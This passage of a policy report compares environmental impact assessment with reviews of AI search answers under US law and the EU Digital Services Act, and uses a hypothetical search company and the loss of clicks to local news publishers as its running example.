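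The people with the most at stake don't all live in one place, and they know different things, so asking them all the same question would miss much of what they know.

| Whom to consult | What to ask | How |
|---|---|---|
| Local publishers and reporters | How much traffic they have lost, how much more they can lose, and whether the list of news sites is right | Confidential accounts sent to the regulator, and one hearing in each country |
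| Volunteer encyclopedia editors | Where new editors come from, and how many arrive through search | Discussion on the encyclopedia's own pages |
| Doctors, librarians and teachers | Which wrong answers cause the most trouble | Short written comments |
| Speakers of languages with few sources | Whether answers based on English sources fit local conditions | Meetings in those languages |
| 1,000 randomly chosen adults in each country | How much loss of local reporting they would accept for quicker answers | A survey that includes people who don't use the service |

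Anyone who thought the assistant's answers about immigration or the war in Ukraine were slanted could submit examples to the independent assessors, who would compare how the assistant treats each side. The company would not ask the public which answers are correct.

The regulators would group the comments by the point they make, so that 10,000 copies of one letter count as one point, and the company would have to answer each point publicly. Publishers would probably challenge the 15 percent limit first. A newspaper that couldn't withstand losing more visits could use its accounts to show that the limit is too high. The company might reply that a lower limit would remove the feature from countries where newspapers are doing well. The regulators could then set a different limit for each country, and each country's media minister would sign its limit and give reasons.

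Changing a number takes an afternoon, so people could keep arguing about it until the last few weeks. Moving the links above the AI answer would mean redesigning the page and repeating the four-week trial, so publishers who want that would have to ask for it in the first month.

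## Does assessment change decisions, and what does it cost?

The hypothetical search company might spend four months on trials and consultation, then launch exactly the page it had designed at the start. Whether a review is worth the time depends partly on how often reviews change anything. Environmental assessment has been practiced for more than fifty years, but researchers have measured its delays more carefully than its effects.

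### Few refusals, many small changes

Governments rarely refuse a project after assessing it. In *Why are projects rarely rejected in environmental impact assessments?*, Fonseca and Gibson (2021) report that authorities seem to approve almost everything, often on condition that the developer reduces the harm. According to Port Strategy's *Renewed calls for environmental reform*, Guardian Australia counted 18 refusals and 806 approvals under Australia's main federal environment law from 2000. Refusals have since become even rarer. From 2022 to October 2025, the Australian government approved 226 projects and rejected two, a coal mine and a solar farm (Campbell, 2025).

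These counts miss the projects that developers abandon. The Canada West Foundation's *The Fate of Projects* found that a growing number of Canadian federal reviews ended with the project terminated, but couldn't determine whether the reviews or the market had caused this. Cashmore and colleagues also cite evidence that a strict system deters developers from proposing the worst projects, which can't be counted because they were never proposed.

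Assessment changes projects much more often than it stops them. Cashmore and colleagues found that British developers had modified their designs in about half to two-thirds of the cases studied. Most of the changes were fine-tuning, and few affected basic choices such as where to build. In one of the studies they reviewed, Wood and Jones asked planning officers whether 40 British decisions would have been different without an assessment. Only one officer thought so. In 47 percent of cases, the officers thought the assessment had made no difference. In the other half, they said it had helped in other ways, such as by supplying information for the conditions attached to an approval.

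Most of this evidence is opinion, and much of it comes from people who carry out assessments for a living. The researcher Emmelin responded to their conclusion that the method works but needs more resources by asking, "what else would one expect an emerging profession to state?" Cashmore and colleagues conclude that assessment influences decisions only moderately, mainly because officials receive a finished report and don't use the findings while they are still choosing. They hypothesize that it does more good by slowly changing companies and public bodies.

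Fewer studies examine what happened to the environment, and their results are less encouraging. Emerson and colleagues describe two US studies with opposite conclusions. One examined several hundred statements about proposed wilderness areas and found that they had little effect on agencies' decisions. The other examined 16 oil and gas projects and found that the predicted damage fell substantially between the draft and final statements. Congress makes the final decision on wilderness areas, whereas the agency that writes an oil and gas statement also decides on the project, so it can act on what it learns. But real damage may not have fallen too, because audits have found some forecasts to be very inaccurate.

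In Australia, University of Queensland researchers measured the wildlife habitat that developers cleared in two states between 2000 and 2015. Projects that officials had exempted from assessment as unlikely to do significant harm caused about half of the habitat loss for threatened species, according to the Biodiversity Council's *New study finds EPBC Act assessment decisions are having little effect* (2024). If officials had sorted the projects well, the exempt projects should have cleared very little. The study can't show how much more habitat the assessed projects would have cleared without an assessment.

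### A duty to study, not to choose well

US law makes refusals especially unlikely, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in the ski resort case, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) doesn't require an agency to choose the least harmful option. Opponents can therefore win only by attacking the study. Thomas, Howe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* that judges can cancel a decision that rests on an inadequate study, but can't order the agency to reduce the harm. The agency can then write a better study and approve the same project.

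Judges may leave an approval in place even after finding a flaw in it. In a case over a lithium mine at Thacker Pass in Nevada, a district court found that officials still had to check whether part of the site held valuable minerals. It let the approval stand in the meantime because it expected the officials to reach the same decision.

Some laws go further. Under the rules for the US Clean Water Act, the Army Corps of Engineers may not let a developer fill in a wetland if a practicable alternative would do less damage to the water. An AI law with a similar rule could require the search company to put links above its AI answers if a trial showed that this would recover most of the lost clicks with little inconvenience to users. A power to refuse launches would probably matter less, judging by Australia, where ministers can refuse projects but hardly ever do.

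### Who writes the study?

Developers usually pay for the assessment, and they have reasons to keep it thin. A quick survey costs less than a thorough one. *The Trouble with Environmental Impact Assessments* (2018), by the conservation scientists' group ALERT, points out that a quick survey is also less likely to find a rare species that could block the project. The ecologist William Laurance writes in *Why environmental impact assessments often fail* (2022) that a surprisingly large number of assessments contain major inaccuracies.

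Officials don't always notice when a developer's report is poor. Cashmore and colleagues describe a British study in which planning officers rated 70 percent of developers' reports as satisfactory, but only 23 percent passed when researchers marked the same reports against a standard checklist. The officers did ask for more information in about 70 percent of cases, whether or not they thought the report was good.

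Governments have tried several ways to make assessments more reliable. Since 2014, EU law has required developers to use competent experts and public authorities to have enough expertise to check the work. The Netherlands has an independent commission whose experts review the studies for complex projects and publish their opinions before the government decides. Under the 1978 US rules, the applicant could pay for the impact statement but not choose its author. The agency wrote the statement or picked a contractor, which had to declare that it had no financial interest in the outcome.

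The United States has since abandoned that last remedy. Rules from 2020 and a 2023 law let applicants prepare their own statements, and a February 2025 memo encouraged agencies to use them, according to *The Council on Environmental Quality Implementation of NEPA Memo* (2025) by ESA, an environmental consultancy. ESA expected agencies that had just lost staff to use applicants' statements as much as possible. The agency remains responsible for the statement. But the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program reports that under rules several agencies adopted in July 2025, staff can't do new research to complete a review. Staff will often have only the applicant's evidence for checking the applicant's claims. Applicants can also get a faster deadline by paying a fee based on the study's expected cost, according to the National Law Review.

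The 1978 arrangement would suit the search company better. The company would pay for the analysis of the trial, and the regulator would choose the analysts. They would still depend on the company's engineers to explain how it counts a click.

### How long does a US impact statement take?

Critics of the Act usually quote the average time an impact statement takes. ACEC, which represents engineering companies, put it at more than 4.5 years in *Permitting Reform to Deliver Critical Infrastructure* (April 2026). That matches the 2010 to 2018 average in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). For 2021 to 2024, the average time from the first public notice to the agency's decision had fallen to 3.8 years.

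The median is much lower, at 2.5 years for the same period. If we count only the time until the agency publishes the final statement, the median for statements finished in 2024 was 2.2 years. The average is higher because a few statements take more than a decade. If five statements take 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 years, the median is 2 years and the average is 4. The council prefers the median as a guide to the typical project. A developer who needs a loan also has to worry about a very long review, since nobody knows at the start which projects will have one. The reported figures include periods when work had stopped, because agencies haven't consistently recorded pauses.

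In 2023 Congress limited impact statements to two years and the shorter environmental assessments to one, though agencies can extend the time. It also limited statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals, and assessments to 75. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) reports that 35 percent of impact statements for energy projects reviewed since then exceeded 300 pages. The median length fell from 260 pages to 212. Appendices don't count towards the limits, so writers can move material there. The statement for the Uinta Basin railway, the project in the *Seven County* case, had about 600 pages and another 3,000 of supporting analysis.

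Most federal actions never need a full impact statement. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported an official estimate in 2014 that about 95 percent of reviews were exemptions and fewer than 1 percent were full statements. Zapatka and Landau found that 91 percent of roughly 32,000 energy reviews were exemptions. These figures don't settle the argument about delay, because many exemptions cover paperwork or research grants, and a single power line that needs a full statement may matter more than hundreds of them.

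Zapatka and Landau also found that building on an earlier study of a whole programme or region may save time. For low-carbon energy projects, a standard impact statement took a median of 1,087 days, while one that built on such a study took 593. The earlier study itself took a median of 914 days, so this method takes longer overall if only one project follows. With two projects the total is 2,100 days (914 + 593 + 593), against 2,174 for two standard statements, and each further project saves about 500 more. The samples were small, so these figures are rough.

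### What causes the delay?

Thomas and colleagues, who are lawyers, blame the law and the lawsuits it allows. Opponents file more than 100 cases a year under the Act. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, found that litigation added an average of 4.2 years to the projects it studied. Those cases had reached the appeals courts and were among the most fiercely contested, so the figure may not apply to ordinary projects. In 2025 the appeals judge Karen Henderson wrote that environmental groups rarely win these cases but benefit anyway, because "delay is the coin of the realm" and developers give up or never apply.

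Defenders of the National Environmental Policy Act blame delays on thin budgets and other permits. *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, by Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, analyzes more than 41,000 US Forest Service decisions from 2004 to 2020. Its statistical model of how long each decision took, based on the level of review, type of activity, region and starting year, explained only 25 percent of the variation. A surprising number of exempt projects took longer than the median environmental assessment, and many environmental assessments took longer than the median impact statement. Ruple and colleagues traced many delays to inadequate budgets, staff turnover, applicants who were slow to send information, and the requirements of other laws.

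They also cite a comparison of about 600 decisions on habitat for endangered species, only some of which had to go through review under the Act. The reviewed decisions took 93 fewer days on average than the others. Reviews probably don't speed up the work, so the offices may have differed in other ways, but the result still counts against the view that the Act is the main cause of delay.

The Forest Service study doesn't rule out the Act as a cause of delay either. Its model didn't include fear of lawsuits among its four factors, so that fear could account for some of the unexplained 75 percent. Ruple and colleagues themselves list it as a cause of delay and unwieldy documents. The two sides disagree most about what would happen without the review. If a mine still needed a water permit from an office with two overworked staff, removing the impact statement might save little time.

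### The US retreat, 2025–2026

The US government has since begun something like that experiment. Since 1978, a single set of rules from the Council on Environmental Quality had governed how all federal agencies carried out the Act. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order behind those rules, and on 25 February the council issued a rule removing them. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, a February memo instructed agencies to put "efficiency and certainty" above every other policy aim, and in May the Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling let agencies trace a project's consequences less far.

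In July seven agencies narrowed their own procedures, making it optional to publish a draft impact statement and giving the public fewer chances to comment. Several moved their procedures out of binding regulations and into guidance, which a later administration can easily rewrite. The council finalised the removal of its own rules in January 2026. In the White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026), the council's chairman, Katherine Scarlett, declared an end to the Act's "regulatory reign of terror". In February the Interior Department confirmed that its staff no longer had to analyse cumulative effects.

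New guidance in April 2026 made exemptions easier to create. It dropped the requirement to monitor past projects first, and it let agencies exempt a type of action without public comment and adopt one another's exemptions without consulting the council again. On 29 June the council withdrew 18 guidance memos issued between 1976 and 2024, calling many of them obsolete. In *The Price of Speed*, Xuereb (2026) calls the changes that began in 2025 the most consequential retrenchment in the Act's history. She adds that the case for them grew partly from good-faith calls to build housing and public transport faster.

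According to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026), agencies had adopted 195 exemptions by the end of June 2026, and emergency procedures at Interior could clear energy and mineral projects in under 28 days. In one case the Forest Service took 16 days to review a plan to harvest 475 acres of trees killed by fire. But a lawyer who specialises in permitting told E&E News, for *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, that the government hasn't released enough data to show whether permitting is faster overall. It will be harder still to learn whether faster reviews miss more harm, because agencies have less duty to check.

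European governments have also been trying to speed up approvals. A 2023 EU directive tells member states to draw up plans designating areas for wind, solar and other renewable energy, and to carry out a strategic assessment of each plan. Most projects in those areas then need no impact assessment of their own, and officials normally have 45 days to check for serious harm that the earlier study missed. In the United Kingdom, a 2023 law gave ministers the power to replace environmental impact assessments with reports that measure projects against government targets. A 2025 law lets some developers in England pay towards a conservation plan for a whole area instead of dealing with certain protected wildlife site by site. The EU's exemption for renewable energy at least requires a prior study of the area, which the new US exemptions do not.

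### Two years or four months?

AI companies release new products much faster than most governments complete an impact statement. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. If an impact statement on Google's AI Overviews had started with their US launch in May 2024 and taken the median 2.2 years, it would have come out in July 2026. By August 2025 Google had already gone further by offering many users AI Mode.

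| Review | Time | New models in that time, at one every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Average US impact statement, to the agency's decision (2021–2024) | 46 months | 15 |
| Median US impact statement finished in 2024 | 26 months | 8 |
| Median US environmental assessment for low-carbon energy | 10 months | 3 |
| The invented search company's plan | 4 months | 1 |
| US emergency review of an energy or mineral project | Under 1 month | 0 |

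If the search company's AI answers save its users 2 million hours a month, as in the earlier invented example, users would lose 44 million hours of savings if the review took 26 months instead of four. The actual loss would be smaller, because many users would get AI answers from a rival. For the same reason, the delay would protect newspapers less than it appeared to.

Four months is about 17 weeks. The regulator would publish the scope and choose the analysts in the first two weeks, which is possible only if showing AI answers by default is already on its list of launches that always need a review. The survey of what people believe, the work on old click records and the public consultation would also have to start in those two weeks. The four-week trial with a small random group would come next, followed by two weeks of analysis. Another four weeks would allow one more trial, perhaps with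 the links above the AI answer. That leaves three weeks to write the report and answer comments, and two for the decision.

This schedule has no spare time. If the company releases a new model every three months, it would probably want to change its model at least once during the 17 weeks. It would have to keep the same version throughout, apart from urgent safety fixes, or find time to repeat the trial.

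The regulator also has to decide what happens if its review isn't finished after four months. If the launch then went ahead automatically, the company would gain by sending its click records late, so the four months should pause whenever the company owes the regulator data. If the launch stayed blocked until the regulator finished, an understaffed office could delay it for years, as Ruple and colleagues found with some Forest Service projects.

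Seventeen weeks is too short to find out how many readers local newspapers can lose. The review would have to get that number from records the five regulators had already collected from newspapers, and every later review could use the same records. If the time savings resembled those for energy projects, this shared study would take less total time than separate ones once a second company applied.

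Judging by the record of environmental assessment, the company would probably get its approval. The review might lead it to move the links up the page, remove AI answers from some news searches or tighten the limit on lost clicks. These changes would be small, but 40 million people use the search page every month.

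## Which rules already require something similar of AI?

Some companies and public bodies already have to study how their AI systems affect society. The closest equivalent to an environmental impact assessment is in the EU's Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet that law's strictest duties for ChatGPT. Other rules deal with software that governments use to make decisions, or with models powerful enough to help someone build a weapon. None of these rules was written to protect public knowledge as a whole, but the Digital Services Act covers much of it.

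### Impact assessment for algorithms

In 2018, researchers at the AI Now Institute in New York proposed algorithmic impact assessment for software that helps public agencies make decisions, such as who gets a welfare payment. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) describes the framework as "similar to an environmental impact assessment". An agency would announce a system before buying it, publish its own study of the likely effects, take public comments and let outside researchers examine the system. Residents could then argue that the agency shouldn't use it at all.

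In 2019 the Canadian government introduced a questionnaire for its departments to complete when they want software to make or support decisions about members of the public. It has about a hundred questions, such as how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The score places the system at one of four levels, and at the two higher levels a person must make the final decision. Good precautions can cut the score by 15 percent, which would move a system that scored 55 percent of the maximum from the third level to the second, where it could decide without a person. The department scores its own system and publishes the result. Few of the questions would suit AI answers on a search page, because an answer about the date of a battle, for example, is not a decision about a person.

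The legal scholar Andrew Selbst explained in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) why such duties weaken inside a company. He says they aim first to make a company think about social harm while it can still change the design, and second to leave a record that regulators can use to write better rules later. The first aim depends on the company's real cooperation. But the people who write the assessment work for a business that wants to sell products and avoid lawsuits, so they tend to interpret a vague duty in its favor. In time the assessment can become a form that the legal department fills in. Selbst thinks the second aim can survive this, since even a reluctant company produces documents when it does an assessment.

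*Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) compares impact assessments in several fields and identifies ten components that any version has to settle, including who can demand an assessment, what triggers it, who carries it out, whether the public can read it and how people who are harmed can get redress. It also warns that the impacts an assessor measures can differ from the harms people suffer, because an impact is only what somebody has chosen to measure. The invented search company's forecast could have this problem. If clicks to local news held steady because people opened more football stories and fewer reports on the council, the company would stay within its 15 percent limit while its users learned less about how their town was run.

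Researchers know little about whether algorithmic assessments improve the systems they assess. The best evidence on whether companies do the assessments comes from a related rule. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that students checked 391 employers' websites and found 18 audit reports. Each employer judges for itself whether the rule covers its tool, so outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 are exempt or breaking the law.

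### What the Digital Services Act covers

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, regulates online services. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services, and the strictest rules take effect four months after it notifies the company. The Commission had designated 28 services by the end of August 2026.

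A designated service must assess its systemic risks, meaning the risks to society that arise from its design, operation or use. Article 34 of the law, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), lists four groups of risk. The examples in the right-hand column are not part of the law.

| Risks a company must assess | How an AI assistant might contribute |
|---|---|
| Spread of illegal content | An answer repeats a libel |
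| Harm to fundamental rights, including the freedom and pluralism of the media | Newspapers lose readers to AI answers |
| Harm to civic discourse, elections and public security | An answer gives the wrong voting date, or presents one side of a debate |
| Harm to public health, to minors and to physical or mental well-being, and gender-based violence | An answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine |

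Media pluralism means that people can choose among many independent sources of news. Because the law names it, a company can't claim that the survival of newspapers is outside its responsibility. Under the law's preamble, companies should also consider material that is misleading but legal. US courts have let California require much less, for the free-speech reasons already described. However, the preamble also directs companies to give particular weight to freedom of expression when they choose remedies.

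Some effects on public knowledge fit these groups badly. A volunteer encyclopedia isn't a news organisation, so its loss of editors would have to count as harm to the broader right to information. Sameness might count as harm to civic discourse if it affected political opinion, but probably not if it affected only wedding speeches. Reliance fits worst, because the law covers only "serious" effects on well-being, and a student writing slightly worse essays two years later isn't a serious effect.

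A company must assess these risks when the strict rules first apply to it, at least once a year after that, and before launching any new function that is "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. This last duty is the closest the law comes to environmental assessment, and it seems clearly to apply when a search engine switches to AI answers by default. But the company makes the first judgement about what is critical, whereas under the EU's environmental directive an authority makes the equivalent judgement and publishes its reasons.

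The assessment must consider how likely and severe each risk is, and how the company's algorithms, advertising and use of data affect it. It must also account for differences between regions and languages, which matters for countries where English sources would fill gaps in local ones.

### Harm the company has to reduce

Article 35 requires companies to respond to the risks they find with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, such as changing the page layout or adjusting an algorithm. US environmental law requires agencies only to study the harm, as the ski resort case established. Under Article 35, a search company that found its AI answers were putting newspapers out of business would have to act. How much it must do is less clear, because the law's preamble says that measures should suit the company's economic capacity and avoid restricting the service unnecessarily. A company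 might accept that it should move the links up the page but argue that removing AI answers from news searches would be disproportionate.

Environmental impact assessment has stronger approval requirements than the Digital Services Act. BC Hydro needed two governments' consent before it could build the Site C dam, whereas a company that has assessed a new feature under the Act can launch it the same day. The Commission can investigate afterwards, demand data, order temporary measures and impose fines.

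In May 2026 the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu 200 million euros for poorly assessing the risks of illegal products on its site, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). A fine that large gives other companies a reason to take their assessments seriously, but it came 19 months after proceedings opened, and a newspaper that had lost a fifth of its readers might not survive that long.

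### Auditors and outside researchers

Each designated service must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit firm can't have sold the company other services related to the same matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Its opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the firm recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists its auditors' recommendations about its risk assessments and other duties.

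These rules are stricter than those for the consultants who write many environmental studies. But the company still picks the auditor, who decides whether the company has obeyed the law. This differs from a post-audit, which is impossible if the assessment contains no forecasts.

Independent researchers can also ask for a company's internal data to study systemic risks. They apply to the Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator in the country where the company is based. They must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to provide what the researchers need, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.

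AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, made one of the first requests in autumn 2025, the week the detailed rules took effect. It asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. Publishers need this figure more than any other, and the invented search company's forecast also depends on it. In environmental assessment the proponent would have to supply such a figure before approval, whereas AlgorithmWatch had to ask for it months after AI Overviews had reached the EU.

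Few researchers have got that far. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six, according to PPC Land. This is a poor start, but the system had existed for only two months, and eight applications are too few to judge it by.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, based on OpenAI's own figure of 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU. Only Google Search, with 364 million, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, already had that status. News reports give several dates for the start of ChatGPT's new duties, including the end of December, but the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives a deadline of January 2027.

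The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers from the model alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million search users are only part of its EU audience, and that the Commission doesn't seem to have said whether ordinary chat is covered. They think there is a case that it is, because the law requires companies to assess "related systems" as well as the service itself.

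The answer will largely determine which effects on public knowledge OpenAI has to study. Lost clicks and badly sourced answers come mainly from the search function. Reliance and persuasion are more likely to arise in long conversations, such as a student's homework session, many of which never involve a web search. If OpenAI assessed only search, it could leave out the setting where experiments have found the largest effects on people's opinions.

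Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers, since the law counts harm to media pluralism as a risk. OpenAI has just begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe and will have to assess those too.

The public will probably wait a long time to read the result. Companies send each assessment to regulators as soon as they finish it, but they need not publish it until three months after they receive the audit report, as DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over!* explains. The first group of services came under the strict rules in August 2023, and their first assessments were due to be published 15 months later, in November 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first assessment would appear in spring 2028. If OpenAI keeps releasing a model every three months or so, the assessment will by then describe a system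 five versions old.

### What companies have published so far

Designated services have now published assessments two years running. Google (2025) says that generative AI is "not inherently a systemic risk" but will bring new risks and require new approaches. It describes teams that attack its own models to find weaknesses, hidden watermarks in AI-made images and text, and a feature that tells users where a search result comes from. Its account of consultation is largely a list of events, including workshops with nearly 200 researchers, a fraud summit with more than 200 experts and an AI summit with 240 ministers and specialists. The assessment does not include what participants objected to or what Google changed as a result.

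Google does give one result that an outsider could in principle check. It reports that changes to its ranking system, part of its work against faked sexual images, cut exposure to explicit images in searches by over 70 percent. A regulator would learn much more from a similar figure for news, such as the share of searches that end in a visit to a news site, than from a list of summits.

Two European advocacy groups, Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy, examined what the second round of reports said about elections and public debate, and found no substantial progress since the first round. According to their paper *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), companies mostly blame "bad actors", such as foreign governments that spread disinformation, and treat their own designs as neutral tools that others misuse. A similar assessment of BC Hydro's dam would cover the risk of sabotage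 but leave out the effects of the reservoir. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the law requires each service to study its own risks.

Liberties and EPD also found that the companies' reports listed many remedies without baselines, measured outcomes or comparisons with what would have happened otherwise. The reports often mentioned consultation but contained no traceable evidence that it had changed a remedy. On a five-point scale, the two groups rated the evidence that remedies work as very weak for Meta and weak for Google. They found that the analysis of Google Search dealt narrowly with election disinformation and credible sources, and did not address how search shapes the information people see.

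Liberties and EPD campaign for stricter regulation, chose their own criteria and worked from published reports, which may leave out confidential evidence that the Commission has seen. But ECNL, another advocacy group, reached similar conclusions about a partly different set of companies. Its *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026) examined five platforms, including TikTok and YouTube, and found vague declarations, too little evidence for companies' claims and uneven attention to different languages and countries. Both reviews found many of the faults that Beanlands and Duinker saw in Canadian impact statements in 1983.

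The reports can also change with the political climate. LinkedIn removed references to earlier commitments on health misinformation and civic integrity, while TikTok said more about election integrity and fact-checking, according to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*. Article 34 was the same in both years, so the law evidently lets companies decide how much to say about these risks.

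### AI Overviews, the closest precedent

Google has already gone through something close to the review that the invented search company faces. Ferrari (2025), citing an answer from the EU's technology commissioner to the European Parliament, reported that Google sent the Commission a special risk assessment of AI Overviews before introducing them in the EU. The Commission was still reviewing the assessment in August 2025, some months after the launch.

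The duty to assess before launch worked at least to the extent that Google did an assessment. But AlgorithmWatch complained that autumn that the details weren't public. Publishers had no draft to comment on, so they couldn't point out a missing harm while Google could still easily change the page, and have had to object afterwards. In September 2025 an alliance of German media and campaign groups complained to their national regulator, calling AI Overviews a "Traffic Killer" for independent media. Publishers also say they can't keep their articles out of the summaries without disappearing from Google's ordinary results, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025).

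Italy's newspaper publishers also complained, and in April 2026 the Italian regulator AGCOM asked the Commission to investigate AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026). Italians had been seeing AI Overviews for about a year by then.

In the Italian complaint, publishers told AGCOM (2026) that AI Overviews had reached Italy, Germany, Spain and several other EU countries but not France, and they credited French regulators for its absence there. An assessor could therefore use France as a control for measuring lost clicks elsewhere, much as German Wikipedia served as a control for the US launch. The comparison would be weaker if French regulators had also helped newspapers in other ways during the same period.

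### Rules for the models themselves

OpenAI also has duties under the AI Act, a separate EU law that sets rules for general-purpose AI models, as PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* notes. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models and names four risks that developers must always assess. Three are help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI.

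The fourth, harmful manipulation, is the most relevant to public knowledge. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. A developer has to set its own limit in advance on how much risk it will accept, test the model, and report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

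The word "strategic" excludes most of what an assessment of public knowledge would examine. A company that secretly told its assistant to argue against a government policy, as researchers did in the basic-income experiment, could well fall under the code. But an assistant that gets dates wrong, draws readers away from newspapers or gives everyone the same paragraph isn't distorting anyone's beliefs on purpose. Developers must also look for other risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a conscientious one could add damage to the press, but it isn't among the four risks that every developer must assess.

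The code also applies to the model rather than the product. A developer can test in a laboratory how persuasive a model is, but can't foresee that a search company will put the model's answers above the links in five countries.

In the United States, reviews of AI systems before public release have concentrated on security. In August 2024 the government's AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before their release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested one model from each company. The published results dealt mainly with whether the models could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, with an explicit focus on national security.

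The center has tested what a model might lead people to believe, but the model was already public. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. This helps anyone who relies on DeepSeek for news about China. But a government decided which political claims were misleading and tested a foreign rival's product for them, so the test would do little to reassure people who fear the state judging people's beliefs.

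### The steps compared

Of these rules, only the Digital Services Act resembles a full environmental assessment closely enough to compare step by step.

| Step | What the Digital Services Act includes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A user threshold, and an assessment before critical new functions | Published reasons when a company decides that a function isn't critical |
| Scoping | Four groups of risk | A regulator's opinion on what each study must cover |
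| Alternatives | Nothing | A comparison with other designs, or with not launching |
| Baseline | Nothing explicit | A measurement of conditions before the launch |
| Prediction | The probability and severity of foreseeable harm | Forecasts precise enough to check |
| Cumulative effects | A yearly overview of risks across services | An estimate of the total harm |
| Public consultation | Encouragement to consult "where appropriate" | Comments on a draft, and a duty to answer them |
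| Decision | Nothing before launch | An authority that can refuse |
| Mitigation | A duty to reduce the risks found | Limits agreed in advance that trigger action |
| Follow-up | Yearly reassessment, audits and access for researchers | A comparison of earlier forecasts with results |

The Digital Services Act is stronger after a launch than before it, whereas environmental assessment tends to be weaker afterwards. Much of the difference arises because legislators wrote the Act mainly for services that already had tens of millions of users, so they concentrated on supervising existing services. This may be the better arrangement for harms that a company can undo by changing a page, but it is much less suitable for harms that are hard to reverse, such as the closure of a newsroom.

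The Commission could fill some of the gaps without a new law. It can already demand any data it needs to check that a company is complying, so it could ask for click records from before a launch and compare them with later ones. Information about alternative designs would be harder to get, because the law doesn't require companies to explain why they rejected them. Liberties and EPD looked for such explanations in the published reports and found none.

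The gap on cumulative effects comes partly from how regulators use the powers they have. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, publishes a yearly report with the Commission on the most common risks across all the services. The first report set out what companies, researchers and campaigners had described, and stated that it wasn't guidance on compliance. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published the second on 1 July. The Board could use these reports to add up a single newspaper's losses across services, since it draws on information from all of them. But each company would need to report a figure that can be added to the others, and companies have so far reported very few figures.

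### Five million users short

None of this would apply to the invented search company, because its 40 million monthly users, all in the EU, fall 5 million short of the threshold. It would have to follow the general rules for all search engines, but it wouldn't have to assess its AI answers, pay for an audit or open its records to researchers.

The threshold is a share of the whole EU's population, so it doesn't reflect how concentrated a service's users are. Suppose a service operated only in Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Greece and Portugal, which together have about 53 million people, and three in four of them used it every month. Local newspapers might depend on it heavily, yet the law would treat it as a smaller risk than a game platform with 46 million users spread across 27 countries.

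If AI answers proved popular and the number of users rose by an eighth, to 45 million, the Commission could designate the company, and its duties would begin four months later. The company would have to include the answers in its first assessment, but it would be too late to study them before launch, and there would be no baseline unless someone had recorded one.

The rules for AI models wouldn't fill the gap. If the company licensed its model from a larger developer, that developer would run the tests, and they wouldn't cover effects on newspapers in Portugal.

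Four products drew readers from the invented newspaper. The larger rival's search summaries and the popular chatbot would probably come under the Digital Services Act if each had enough users. The phone maker's news digest might not, because it is neither a search engine nor a platform where people post. The search company's answers, which led to the paper losing its reporter, would need no assessment.
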